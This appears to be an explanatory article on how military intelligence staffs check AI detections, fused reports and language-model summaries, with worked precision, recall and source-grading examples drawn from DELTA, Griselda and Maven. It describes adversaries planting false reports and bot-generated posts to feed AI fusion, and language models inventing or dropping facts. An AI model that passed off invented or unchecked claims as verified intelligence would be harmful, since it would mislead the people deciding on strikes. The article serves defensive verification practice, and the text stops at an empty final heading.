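# Human checking of AI outputs and tiered access in military intelligence systems

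## What the systems produce and what the two controls do

Military intelligence staffs use artificial intelligence (AI) to work through more imagery, video and text than they could review themselves. The software marks objects in pictures, combines reports from many sources into one account of a place or unit, and writes summaries. Some of its output is wrong, and armed forces use two controls to keep the errors from spreading. One is verification, in which a person checks that an output is true and current before others rely on it. The other is tiered access, which lets each group of users see or change only certain parts of the system.

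Ukraine's main system of this kind is DELTA, battlefield software that combines drone video, satellite feeds, sensor data and updates from front-line troops into one shared picture (Averre, *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*, 2026). Griselda, a Ukrainian system that connects to DELTA, uses AI to process thousands of messages from satellites, drones, social media, news outlets and breached enemy databases, according to Odessa Journal's *Ukraine has developed a unique AI-based intelligence gathering system*. The US counterpart is the Maven Smart System, a government-owned platform developed by the company Palantir. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps for commanders and analysts (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

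Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by 22 September, Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). The Pentagon official James Mazol tied the rise to the war with Iran. Officials cited by Terrill say Maven takes in about 6 million pages of text a day. In mid-2026, Ukraine's defence ministry counted more than 8 million new objects on DELTA's map every month and more than 75,000 video streams a day, according to *Over 6,600 enemy targets hit daily in DELTA combat system*. An automatic detector called Avengers is available for the streams.

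The reported numbers are larger for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general portal for commercial language models. Mazol said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it and that about half a million did so nearly every day, according to Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that a day later his colleague Cameron Stanley spoke of up to 2 million users a week, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 1.7 million. The portal also helps with back-office work, so neither number measures intelligence use. All of these counts come from the ministries that run the systems, and they cover accounts, pages and map entries, so they don't show how many finished assessments rely on AI output.

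### Three kinds of output

An object detection is a mark on an image or video frame, usually a box with a label and sometimes a confidence score. *Hé lộ vũ khí uy lực nhất của Ukraine*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, describes live drone video at a Ukrainian command post with coloured frames drawn on it. Green frames marked Russian equipment, blue marked Ukrainian forces, and orange marked cases where the two were hard to tell apart. When a red frame appeared for a running Russian soldier, the duty officer typed in the soldier's coordinates, and a diamond appeared on the live map for all nearby units. Within minutes, three attack drones had taken off.

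US imagery analysts also start from detections. MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* reports Rear Admiral Michael Baker of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, as saying that analysts there first run computer vision over images and that the results help show which ones deserve a look. The software therefore influences which images a person opens, and an image without detections may get no human attention.

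A fused report combines several sources into one record about a place, a unit or an object. DELTA joins drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images, and an officer who opens the record of an enemy vehicle can see when someone first spotted it, how many times Ukrainian forces have struck it and who did so. That helps units avoid using drones on wrecks, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Секрет українських перемог*, which relays reporting by the New York Times. The inputs can vary widely. US Central Command's Maven takes in 179 live feeds, according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* describes how DELTA also holds information from informants in occupied territory, who use government apps and chatbots. The user sees one clean entry, which can contain an error from any of the inputs. Tracing the error requires provenance, the record of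 where an item came from, when, and who or what changed it.

Language models, the software behind chatbots, write summaries and answer questions in ordinary prose. During the Iran war, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built a tool inside Maven that collected State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect access, basing or overflight. Another tool summarised the previous 24 hours of aircraft and cargo movements for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four to five person-hours. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* takes these figures from one official's interview with DefenseScoop and warns that DefenseScoop reported no independent verification. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* makes a similar claim, that an agent for spot reports, the short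 notices staff send about an event as it happens, cut the process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Such savings shrink when someone has to read the underlying cables to check the summary.

A reader may not know that a machine wrote the text. NGA introduced a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products in 2025, according to Edwards (2026), in *Rear Adm. Michael Baker*. The disclosure is useful because it identifies the machine as the author, but it does not show whether anyone checked the text against its sources.

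### How an output can be wrong

A checker is the operator or analyst who accepts, corrects or rejects a machine output. The errors that matter to a checker differ mainly in how much of them is visible on the screen.

| Error | Example | What the checker sees |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A box marks a shadow as a vehicle | Usually visible, because the picture contradicts the box |
| Wrong label | A box marks a civilian lorry as a military one | Visible if the picture is sharp enough |
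| Miss | A vehicle under netting gets no box | Hidden: nothing draws the eye to it |
| Out-of-date record | The map still shows a battery that left last week | Hidden, unless the entry carries a date and the checker looks for newer evidence |
| Planted falsehood | A fake message places troops in an apartment block | Hidden: the message looks like a real one |
| Invented text | A summary mentions an airfield closure that no cable contains | Hidden in the summary, visible once the checker opens the cables |

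A human checker can see even the visible errors only if the picture is clear enough, and the software's confidence score is a poor substitute for a clear picture. An experimental US Air Force targeting model was right about 25% of the time in real conditions in 2021, while its confidence score was 90%, a general told Defense One in remarks that Military Times repeats. The general blamed the training data.

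Out-of-date records are hard to detect because everything in them may once have been correct. A checker who compares the coordinates with the old photograph will find no error. Reports of the strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 suggest that an out-of-date record was involved.

Adversaries routinely plant false information in war. Griselda's makers began with a chatbot that collected reports from the public, and they soon had to deal with two sources of bad information. Some civilians made honest mistakes. Russian forces also often tried in the first months of the invasion to direct Ukrainian forces onto civilian sites, Dmytro Shamrai of the project told the Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua (2024). *Integration of Artificial Intelligence within Intelligence Structures* (Frunzeti and Iftime, 2026) adds that an adversary can flood the online environment with false material,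 stage diversions on the ground, or break into the system and manipulate it. Checking the image doesn't catch a staged diversion, because a dummy tank that is convincing enough to fool the detector also fools the person checking its label against the image.

Two standard measures of the machine's performance are precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that it finds. A checker sees the false alerts that lower precision but not the missed objects that lower recall.

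precision = correct alerts ÷ all alerts

recall = real objects found ÷ all real objects present

Suppose that 100 vehicles stand in an area and the software raises 90 alerts, of which 70 are correct. Precision is 70 ÷ 90, or about 78%, and recall is 70 ÷ 100, or 70%. If a perfect checker then rejects all 20 false alerts, precision rises to 100%, but recall stays at 70% because the other 30 vehicles never produced an alert to check. Checking alerts can improve only precision. To raise recall, someone has to search the raw imagery, or the software has to raise more alerts, which gives the checker more false ones to reject.

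Published performance figures give only a partial picture of the errors these systems make. Ukraine's defence ministry claims that its detection system finds 70% of all targets in real time, according to the defence publisher Janes. That figure measures recall, so it does not show how many alerts were false. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting on semi-autonomous drones captures less than half of the targets because of camouflage. The best-known figures for Maven are Pentagon data reported by Bloomberg in 2024. The system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. These accuracy figures do not show how the errors divide between false alarms, misses and wrong labels. They are also two years old, and they compare the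 machine with the analyst, although the practical question is how well an analyst performs when using the machine's output.

### Verification and approval

Verification establishes whether the vehicle is there now and whether the label fits it. Approval is a commander's decision to act on information. It involves matters that checkers don't decide, such as the mission's priorities, the risk to troops and the likely harm to civilians.

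Checking and approval can happen independently. A checker may confirm that an object is a tank, and the commander may still leave it alone because it is beside a hospital. A commander can also lawfully approve an item that nobody has checked. For example, sending a drone to investigate a raw report is normal practice, and is often how the report gets checked. The rule for attacks is stricter. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which Ukraine has ratified and the United States has not, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. What is feasible depends on the time and means available, so even a lawful order to strike does not prove that anyone compared the machine output with fresh evidence.

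In Maven's Target Workbench, operators click to approve or disapprove targets, rank them by priority and send orders to weapons systems, according to Hvylya. A click records a decision, but unless the system also requires operators to record what they looked at, an investigator cannot later tell whether they checked the target first. Responsibility for the strike does not depend on whether they did. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at US Central Command, said that a commander will ultimately answer for a strike, "not a machine or a software engineer", according to Military Times.

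The word "verified" is also used for a check made after a strike. Ukrainian troops upload video of their drone strikes to DELTA, and specialists at Brave1, the government's defence-technology programme, verify the results, as Averre describes. This check establishes what the drone hit, but it comes too late to correct the information used to send the drone there.

### Clearance, need-to-know, role and tier

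A clearance is a government's finding that it can trust a person with information up to a certain level of secrecy. Under the need-to-know principle, a person with a clearance may see only the information their job requires. A role is a person's job function, such as duty officer or imagery analyst.

A layer is a set of data or functions that administrators can open to some users and close to others. Drone video might be one layer and the identities of informants another. An access tier is the set of layers and actions available to one group of users.

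In the United States, the broadest division of access is by network. Harper reports Mazol as saying that the Pentagon would extend commercial AI models from its controlled unclassified network to SIPRNet for secret material, JWICS for top secret, and the closed compartments of Special Access Programs. Maven accounts are also divided by network. The Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October 2026, but people can get accounts only in the network domains they are already authorised to use, according to Terrill. Two Marines with Maven accounts may therefore work from different data. Foreign partners add further groups of users. Militarnyi's *Germany First to Gain Access to Ukraine’s DELTA System* (2026) announced the first foreign access to DELTA, which requires a decision about which layers German users can open.

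Within a layer, a permission can allow four things:

- Read: open an item and look at it.
- Add: enter a new item, or a correction to an old one.
- Confirm: mark an item as checked, so that others can rely on it.
- Administer: change the settings of the system and the permissions of other users.

Access limits affect the accuracy of the record, although people usually defend them on grounds of secrecy, since each extra reader is another possible source of leaks. The Ukrainian duty officer who typed in a set of coordinates changed the map for all the units around him. When many people can add entries, the map fills quickly but takes in more mistakes and planted reports. Restricting that permission to a few people reduces those errors, but old entries stay on the map for longer because the soldier who can see that the battery has left can't remove it.

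A correction also requires evidence, and a person's access tier determines whether they can see it. For example, an analyst may be able to edit a detection but not open the satellite image behind it, which leaves her no grounds for accepting or distrusting the label. A colleague who can open the image may have only read permission on the map, so neither of them can correct the entry alone.

Administrators often have good reason to remove the origin from a report before it goes to a lower tier, since the origin may expose an informant or an intercept. But a user in that tier may then treat one report as confirmation of another when both came from the same informant.

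## Checking one report or detection

A check begins with one item on a screen, which may be a civilian's message, a box on a video frame or a paragraph of generated text. Ukrainian practice, NATO's grading scale and the American standards for written intelligence each cover part of the job. Put in order, the parts make eight steps:

1. Open the source evidence, meaning the original photograph, video, message or document.
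2. Check the place and the time. Landmarks in the picture should match the map, and the time that counts is when someone made the observation, which can be long before the upload.
3. Look up earlier records of the place and the object. They may show that the item is a duplicate or that it contradicts something already on the map.
4. Look for confirmation from a source that did not get its information from the first one.
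5. Grade the source and the content separately, since a dependable source can pass on a mistake and a stranger can be right.
6. Choose a label that is no more precise than the evidence.
7. Record who decided, on what evidence and why.
8. Set a time for the next check.

The quickest steps come first because they can end the check. If the photograph shows a different village, the checker doesn't need to look for a second source. A checker who runs out of time can still pass an item on, but the grade and the label should show which checks are missing.

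### A civilian report in Griselda

Griselda's co-founder Dmytro Shamrai described a typical check to Lebedeva (2024), in *Turns chaotic data into goals for the Armed Forces*. A message arrives that Russian troops have turned the cultural centre in the village of Ivankove into a barracks and have a lot of equipment around it. The system gathers data on whether Russians were there before, how many and when, what happened there yesterday and a week ago, and what else is nearby. It compares the report with satellite images, electronic intelligence, open sources and other data to see whether they match. An operator then decides whether there is enough confidence in the report.

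Two operators work on each shift. Shamrai said that the process often takes a few seconds and that a new operator can learn the job in a few hours. Militarnyi's *Ukraine develops intelligence system based on artificial intelligence* reports an announcement by the government minister Mykhailo Fedorov that someone receives information 28 seconds after it appears in the system. It also reports the developers' claim of four levels of verification. Neither article describes the four levels or specifies how many involve a person.

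Nobody can open a satellite image, an intercept and a week of earlier reports in a few seconds, so the operator is presumably judging a comparison that software has already put together. If the software has missed a report or counted one twice, the operator will probably not notice. A few hours of training may be enough to learn the screen and the rules for accepting a report, but that seems far too little time to learn to recognise a decoy in an aerial photograph. Neither article includes an error rate, so we cannot tell whether the speed reduces accuracy.

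Griselda holds no data on Ukrainian positions, according to Militarnyi. This protects Ukrainian troops if an enemy breaks into the system, but an operator can't use it to rule out that the soldiers in the cultural centre are Ukrainian. Someone with access to that data has to do so after the report reaches DELTA or another military system. Shamrai said that his team, which includes civilians, does not know what the military decides to do with its reports. This separates verification from approval, but an operator who accepts a false report may never learn of the mistake unless the unit that received it reports back.

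### A video detection in DELTA

In DELTA, the check can start from a picture. James Andreasen, a US Army warrant officer who spent six months with the American assistance group for Ukraine, describes the sequence in an article for the Modern War Institute. He watched parts of the process himself, but he is not a neutral source because he wants the US Army to buy DELTA.

In one example, an operator has thirty live feeds open in Vezha, DELTA's video tool, selected by unit and area. The Avengers detector analyzes the connected video in the background. When it finds a probable vehicle, an alert flashes beside the feed. The operator looks at the picture, classifies the object and publishes it to a DELTA layer. The entry includes the coordinates, the time, the image, the source and the operator's handle. Everyone with permission to see that layer receives the entry immediately.

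Operators classify an object only as specifically as the image supports. They may label it "car", "howitzer" or "personnel" and mark it as friendly, enemy or unknown. An operator who writes "howitzer" for a long shape under a net gives a commander a reason to use a scarce weapon on it. A vaguer label does little harm, because a crew with a better view can refine it later.

Other people check the entry after publication. Analysts at 2IIC, an intelligence cell that supports Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, combine it with other reports and correct it. An electronic warfare team may recognise a transmitter that a video analyst cannot identify. Anyone with doubts can open the image, or message the crew to ask whether the vehicle is still moving.

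This order puts speed ahead of a second check. In Andreasen's example, the local commander has already delegated the authority to act, and another unit can attack as soon as the entry appears. If the operator has mistaken a civilian van for a military one, the correction may arrive after the strike. Checking after publication suits objects that stay on the map for days, but when units attack an object within minutes, the first operator may be the only person who checks it before the strike.

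A later checker can open the evidence only if it has stayed attached to the entry. In the US Army, Andreasen writes, a target can cross several systems before anyone assigns a weapon to it, and soldiers pass the information between systems using voice calls, screenshots, spreadsheets and retyped coordinates. The person who receives it may have only a grid reference and a cropped picture, without the video or a way to question the crew. Mistyping a digit of the grid reference also adds an error that was not in the machine's output.

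Checking earlier records in DELTA helps prevent duplicate entries when vehicles move. A vehicle that disappears under trees and reappears two kilometres away can show up as two on the map if the second crew creates a new entry instead of adding to the old one. Andreasen lists duplicate reports and stale tracks among the failures that units should train for. He says a DELTA object can hold a timestamp, previous observations and a current status, but he does not mention a field for the reason behind a classification or the time of the next check.

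Adding a reason and a time for the next check to each entry would take little work. A reason such as "enemy lorry, same markings as the column seen at 14:10" lets a later checker test the original judgement instead of guessing at it. The time for the next check should depend on how fast the object can change. A lorry on a road may need another look within minutes and a dug-in gun within a day. Buildings are harder because their use can change without any alteration visible from above, so an old entry can look current for years. A fixed date for re-checking is most useful for these entries, since nothing else would prompt anyone to look again.

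### When three reports count as one

After the Kakhovka dam was destroyed in June 2023, volunteers asked Griselda's team to help sort rescue messages. Shamrai told Lebedeva that there could be 50 messages about one person who had already left. People stranded on a roof had asked all their friends to write to every service and chat they could find, so the 50 messages contained about as much evidence as one.

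Suppose a checker puts the chance that troops are using the cultural centre at 20%, which gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Three messages then report troops there, and each is three times as likely to arrive if the claim is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the checker multiplies the odds by three for each independent report.

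Three independent reports: 0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75, and 6.75 ÷ 7.75 ≈ 87%

Three copies of one post: 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and 0.75 ÷ 1.75 ≈ 43%

If two of the messages share an origin and the third is separate, the result is about 69%. The error grows with the number of copies. A checker who counts five copies as five reports gets about 98%, though the evidence still supports only 43%. The starting figure and the factor of three are assumptions, and few units will have the data to measure them for civilian messages. Whatever the numbers are, a copy adds no evidence if the person who passed it on did no checking. A neighbour who walks past the building before reposting the message does add some evidence.

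In *From Unreliable Sources*, Tucker defines independence as the absence of information passing between the sources. Sources can be connected in other ways and still be independent. For example, a witness may agree to talk only because he hears that another witness has talked, but the two accounts are independent if he never learned what the other one said. To check independence, an analyst traces each report back towards its origin and looks for a point where the paths meet.

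Agreement on details is useful evidence, but people often infer too much from it. In Tucker's example, an analyst asks two people to guess a seven-digit code. The chance that they give the same number at random is one in ten million, so if they do, something connects their answers. Similarly, two residents who both report eleven lorries and a field kitchen behind the cultural centre probably did not invent the details independently. They may both have seen the lorries, or they may have read the same Telegram post. Identical wording, a reused photograph or a shared mistake suggests the post. Differences in style and small contradictions suggest separate witnesses, although an adversary can add these deliberately.

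Sources can also agree without copying each other because they want the same outcome. Tucker gives the example of exile accounts of Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war, many of which came from opposition groups with an interest in an invasion. Those groups would probably have made the same claims whether or not the weapons existed. In the calculation above, a report that is equally likely whether or not its claim is true has a factor of one, so it does not change the odds.

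Relayed reports lose reliability at each link. Tucker multiplies the reliabilities of the links, so if a person who preserves 90% of what he hears passes on an account that was 50% reliable, the relayed account is 45% reliable. A civilian who writes that her cousin saw the lorries has sent a report with two links, though this may not be obvious from the form of the message.

AI fusion can hide all of this from the checker. Suppose a resident posts on Telegram that troops have moved into the cultural centre. A local news channel rewrites the post, and another resident sees the news and reports it to the military's chatbot. The software files all three items under the same building, and a language model summarises them as "residents and local media report troops at the cultural centre". Nothing in that line is false, but a reader would reasonably take it for confirmation. The paraphrase has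 also removed the identical phrases that would have exposed the copying. If another unit's software takes in the summary, the summary can come back as a fourth report.

An adversary can produce the same effect on purpose. DFRLab's *Digital occupation* (2025) analysed 3,634 automated accounts that spread pro-Russian propaganda in Telegram channels used by people in occupied Ukraine. The accounts show that one operator can fill local channels with posts that seem to come from thousands of people, but they were meant to influence residents and are not evidence that Russia feeds false target reports to Ukrainian software in this way. In *Anchoring Intelligence*, Krohley (2025) argues that newer AI agents can run thousands of accounts, each with its own posting history, and can also fabricate satellite images. He warns that American military systems such as Maven draw on this material. Krohley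 runs an advisory firm and is arguing for more first-hand human reporting, but the arithmetic is consistent with his conclusion that an observation by someone at the scene may be worth more than any number of posts of unknown origin.

The practical remedy is to have the software count origins as well as messages, so that an entry could show "three messages, one known origin". If the software can't establish the origins, the checker should treat matching messages as one report until there is evidence that they are separate. When administrators have to conceal an informant, they can replace the name with a code, so that users can see that two reports came from the same person without learning who it is.

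### Grading the source and the content

NATO intelligence staffs grade a report with a letter for the source and a number for the content. This system, also known as the Admiralty Code, has been widely used in defence and security since the 1940s (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025). Dragos transcribed the definitions of the grades from a 2003 NATO agreement, STANAG 2511, which NATO has since replaced.

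The letters describe the source's record. An A source is tried and trusted. A B source has succeeded in the past but leaves some doubt in the particular case, and a C source has an occasional record that supports some confidence. A D source has been unreliable more often than not, and an E source has proved unworthy of any confidence. F is for a source that nobody has used before.

The numbers describe how the content fits with other information. The examples in the last column apply them to the cultural centre.

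| Grade | Test in the 2003 definitions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, confirmed by other sources | The report certainly comes from a different source than the existing information | An intercepted call also places troops in the building, and the resident could not have known of it |
| 2, probably true | Independence is uncertain, but earlier reports make the claim likely enough | Several good messages describe the troops, though some may be copies |
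| 3, possibly true | Little confirmation, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour | Russian units have used public buildings nearby |
| 4, doubtful | The report tends to conflict with known behaviour | Units in this area have always slept in the forest |
| 5, improbable | The report positively contradicts earlier information | A drone crew recorded the building as burnt out yesterday |
| 6, truth cannot be judged | There is nothing to compare it with | Nobody has reported on the village before |

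Staff must choose the letter and the number independently. A probably true report from a usually reliable source gets B2. If nobody can judge whether the report is true, it gets B6. The message about the barracks comes from a first-time sender and starts at F6, because staff cannot yet judge either the sender or the content. If records then show that Russian units often occupy such buildings, the grade becomes F3. If an intercept from a separate source confirms the message, the grade becomes F1, with the letter still F because the sender's reliability is still unknown.

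The scale has well-known weaknesses. "Usually reliable" has no percentage attached, so two analysts can mean different things by it. According to 2019 work by Irwin and Mandel, cited by Tucker, most sources get a B2 because that grade sounds positive without sounding overconfident. A grade that common does not help a reader choose between reports. Tucker also points out that the scale has no rule for combining the letter and the number into a probability. The letter corresponds roughly to how strongly the report should move an analyst's belief, and the number to how plausible the claim was beforehand. An adversary can also exploit the letter by supplying many true but unimportant reports before one harmful lie.

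A machine's letter seems easier to assign than a person's because engineers can test a detector on thousands of images, but the results hold only for similar conditions. A detector rated B on clear summer video may rate only a D in snow. The letter should be F for a new version or an unfamiliar region until someone has tested the detector in that case. One letter for the whole system would hide these differences. A fused report needs a separate letter for each input rather than a single letter overall.

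For a detector, the factor that the worked example had to assume can be calculated by dividing the share of real vehicles that trigger an alert by the share of empty scenes that do. Ukraine's defence ministry claims a 70% detection rate for Avengers. At that rate, an alert would multiply the odds that a vehicle is there by 10 if the detector also raised alerts on 7% of comparable empty scenes, but by only 2 if it did so on 35%.

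The number fits machine output less well. A second alert from the same detector on the same video does not meet the test for a 1, because both alerts have the same origin. Two detectors trained on the same data are only partly independent, since the same decoy may fool both. Drone video and an intercept are much more independent of each other.

A correct report that something has changed can also receive a poor grade, because grades 4 and 5 depend on conflict with earlier information, which may be out of date. If the map has shown a battery in a field for three months, a new image of the empty field contradicts the record. A checker who applies the definitions mechanically will mark the new image "improbable", and software that calculates the grade from stored records will do so every time. The checker should compare the dates before lowering the newer report's grade because of the conflict.

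### Putting the judgement into words

For written assessments, American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015, amended 2022). Analysts who express a probability must use one of two sets of terms, in which each term stands for a range of probabilities.

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
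| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

On this scale, it is "very likely" that troops are in the cultural centre if the three reports are independent, but "unlikely" if they are copies of one report. A mistake about the reports' origins can therefore reverse what the reader of the finished product believes.

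The directive distinguishes confidence from probability. Probability refers to the event, and confidence to the basis for the judgement, including the amount and quality of source material. ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. An analyst could write: "Russian troops are very likely using the cultural centre as a barracks. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because the residents' reports have separate origins but the latest satellite image is four days old."

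Likelihood and confidence are difficult to keep apart in practice. The National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper written in 2019, calls it nonsensical to pair "almost certainly" with "low confidence", since weak evidence can't support a claim of near certainty. Most American agencies agreed on three levels of confidence (high, moderate and low) but disagreed about the criteria. All of them put the quality of the sources first, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. The paper also describes an apparent habit of settling on "moderate". The directive did not define the levels when the paper was written, and the amended text still doesn't.

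The directive doesn't mention AI either, and its probability terms are easy to misapply to machine scores. A detector's score of 0.90 doesn't establish a 90% probability that the detection is correct, so nobody should translate it directly into "very likely". The experimental Air Force model that a general described to Defense One had a score of 90% but was about 25% accurate, so its detections were "unlikely" to be correct in the directive's terms. To convert a score properly, engineers collect earlier detections with scores near 0.90 from similar conditions, count how many were correct, and give the checker that share. The score also can't replace the analyst's confidence level, because a person has to support that level with reasons a reader can examine, such as the age of the image or the absence of a second source.

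Much of the rest of the directive applies to AI output with little change. Analysts must describe the age of their information, possible deception and gaps in the evidence. They should consider other explanations and explain when a judgement differs from an earlier one. For the cultural centre, other explanations include a unit that has already moved on, a decoy and a shelter for displaced civilians. The possibility of a shelter should change what the checker looks for, because lorries outside the building would not rule it out.

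### Checking generated text

A generated summary can mix accurate, distorted and invented statements without any change in tone. A person has to check each claim separately, since one sentence may contain several. For each claim, the checker finds the relevant passage in the cited document and compares the two. Names, dates and numbers are quick to compare, but conditions and hedges need more care because they are easily lost when software shortens a text.

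Suppose a summary for a transport staff contains the line "The airfield closes to foreign military flights on Friday", citing an embassy cable. The cable exists and concerns the right airfield, but in it an embassy officer writes that the ministry plans to close the airfield on Friday unless parliament objects. The summary's claim is wrong because it presents a conditional plan as certain. A checker who only confirms that the cable exists will miss this error.

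Some claims will have no supporting passage because they are conclusions. "The ministry plans to close the airfield" is information from a cable, but "The closure will delay the deployment" is a judgement that possibly no diplomat ever wrote. ODNI requires analysts to distinguish the two. In generated text, the distinction also shows the checker which statements to trace to a document and which ones a person must either adopt, with reasons, or delete. Probability terms belong in the second group. A language model can produce "very likely" because the phrase is common in intelligence reports, without anyone having weighed the evidence.

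Tracing citations can't reveal an omission. In the airfield example, a cable from the following day may report that parliament has objected, and the summary may not cite it. To find that cable, the checker needs to know which documents the tool searched, which it retrieved and which it used. The best places to look are the newest documents on the subject and the ones the tool retrieved but did not cite. A keyword search outside the tool is also worthwhile, since a fault in the tool's search may have caused the omission.

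The American standards also help with this part of the check. Under Directive 203, analytic products should acknowledge significant contrary information, and recurring products such as daily crisis reports should note any change in judgement. A checker can compare today's generated summary with yesterday's and ask about every item that has disappeared. If the crisis at the airfield is missing, it may be over, or the model may have left it out. Directive 206 covers sourcing, and ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* lists a companion standard for publicly and commercially available information, where copies are most common.

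Asking the same model whether its summary is correct does not count as independent confirmation. It may catch some slips, but the model may also repeat its original errors. The checker should mark each claim as traced, not traced, or analyst's judgement, so that later readers can see which claims a person compared with the documents. A single signature under a page of text does not show this.

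## Choosing which outputs a person checks

A full check of one item takes minutes, and the software produces far more than a staff could check at that pace. Someone has to decide which outputs a person looks at before others rely on them. The basic policies are:

- Check every output.
- Set a threshold on the machine's confidence score and check only the outputs on one side of it.
- Check a sample and release the rest.
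- Release everything unchecked, with a label that warns the reader.

A unit can use different policies for different outputs. The choice depends on the harm a wrong output could do, how soon the information goes out of date and whether anyone can undo the result. It also depends on staffing, and rough arithmetic can rule out certain policies.

### How much time each output can get

According to Lebedeva, the military received about 4,000 targets a week from Griselda's system in 2023, and two operators worked on each shift. If two operators were on duty at every hour of the week and one of them checked each target once, they would have had an average of about five minutes per target.

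2 operators × 7 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes = 20,160 operator-minutes a week

20,160 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 5 minutes per target

The five-minute average is calculated from those assumptions, not a figure from Griselda, and it is probably too high. It leaves out breaks and the reports that operators rejected, because the 4,000 counts only targets that reached the military. If operators rejected one report for every one they passed, the average falls to two and a half minutes. Reports also come in bursts. If half of a day's targets arrive within four hours, operators have about 1.7 minutes for each.

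Even so, the operators seem to have had more time per decision, on average, than the few seconds they often took. At ten seconds each, 4,000 decisions take about 11 of the week's 336 operator-hours, so a shortage of staff probably doesn't explain why they decided so quickly. The demand for fast delivery may explain it better. If a report has to reach its user within 28 seconds, the time Militarnyi gives for Griselda, nobody can spend five minutes checking it first, however many operators there are. A unit that wants both fast delivery and long checks has to release some items first and check them afterwards.

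The numbers for DELTA are much larger. In the war's third year, Ukrainian personnel were entering more than 600,000 enemy objects a month, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* If a second person spent one minute checking each entry, the checks would take 10,000 hours a month, or about 14 people on duty at all hours. The defence ministry counted 8 million new objects a month in mid-2026, which would require about 185 people on duty at all hours.

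When volumes are this high, a policy of checking every output leaves people time only to glance at each one. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025), Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, spoke of millions of detections a day. Checking two million a day at ten seconds each would take about 700 analysts working eight-hour shifts. He also described an Army goal for units to choose or dismiss a thousand targets in an hour, and a targeting cell of 20 people that had matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. If those 20 people had to make a thousand decisions an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

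### What a check does to precision and recall

Suppose 1,000 vehicles are visible in the video and Avengers finds 700 of them, matching the 70% rate in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*. The announcement includes no precision figure. If precision is 80%, the software raises 875 alerts, 175 of them false. Suppose also that the checker keeps 95% of the true alerts and rejects 90% of the false ones.

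True alerts kept: 700 × 0.95 = 665

False alerts left: 175 × 0.10 = 17.5

Precision after the check: 665 ÷ 682.5 ≈ 97%

Recall after the check: 665 ÷ 1,000 = 66.5%

Checking the alerts makes the map much more trustworthy but slightly less complete, because the checker wrongly threw out 35 vehicles. The detector missed another 300, which no check of its alerts can recover.

The same example, with a few more assumptions, shows how the policies compare. Suppose 500 of the alerts have high confidence scores and 95% of those are correct, while the other 375 have low scores and 60% of those are correct. In the last row of the table, engineers have lowered the minimum score for showing an alert, so the software finds 800 of the vehicles but also raises 800 false alerts.

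| Policy | Alerts checked | False alerts released | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything unchecked | 0 | 175 | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| Check a random tenth | 88 | 159 | 81.4% | 69.7% |
| Check low scores, release high scores | 375 | 40 | 94.5% | 68.9% |
| Check everything | 875 | 18 | 97.4% | 66.5% |
| Check high scores, discard low scores | 500 | 3 | 99.4% | 45.1% |
| Show more alerts and check everything | 1,600 | 80 | 90.5% | 76.0% |

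Checking only the low-scoring alerts removes most of the false alerts with 43% of the work. It also keeps more real vehicles than checking everything, because a checker who sees fewer true alerts wrongly rejects fewer. Discarding the low-scoring alerts gives the highest precision, so a manager who looked only at that measure would choose it, but it loses more than half of the vehicles. Showing more alerts adds 95 vehicles to the map compared with the ordinary full check, but it requires 725 more checks and adds about 60 more false entries.

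To find the remaining vehicles, someone has to search the pictures that produced no alert, which is slow. Whitworth said in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* that the object of interest fills about 0.02% of the field of view in a picture from space. A person checking a box looks at about that share of the picture, while a person searching for misses has to look at all of it. Most units could spare the time for that only where a miss would be especially serious, such as along a road that a convoy is about to use.

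Ukrainian crews apparently still find many objects without the Avengers detector. CSIS reports that users of DELTA's video tool identified over 4,000 objects a day, or about 28,000 a week. At around the same time, Avengers was detecting 12,000 pieces of equipment a week, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*. The counts may overlap and may cover different kinds of object, so they are not a sound basis for calculating the detector's recall.

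### What the published accuracy figures measure

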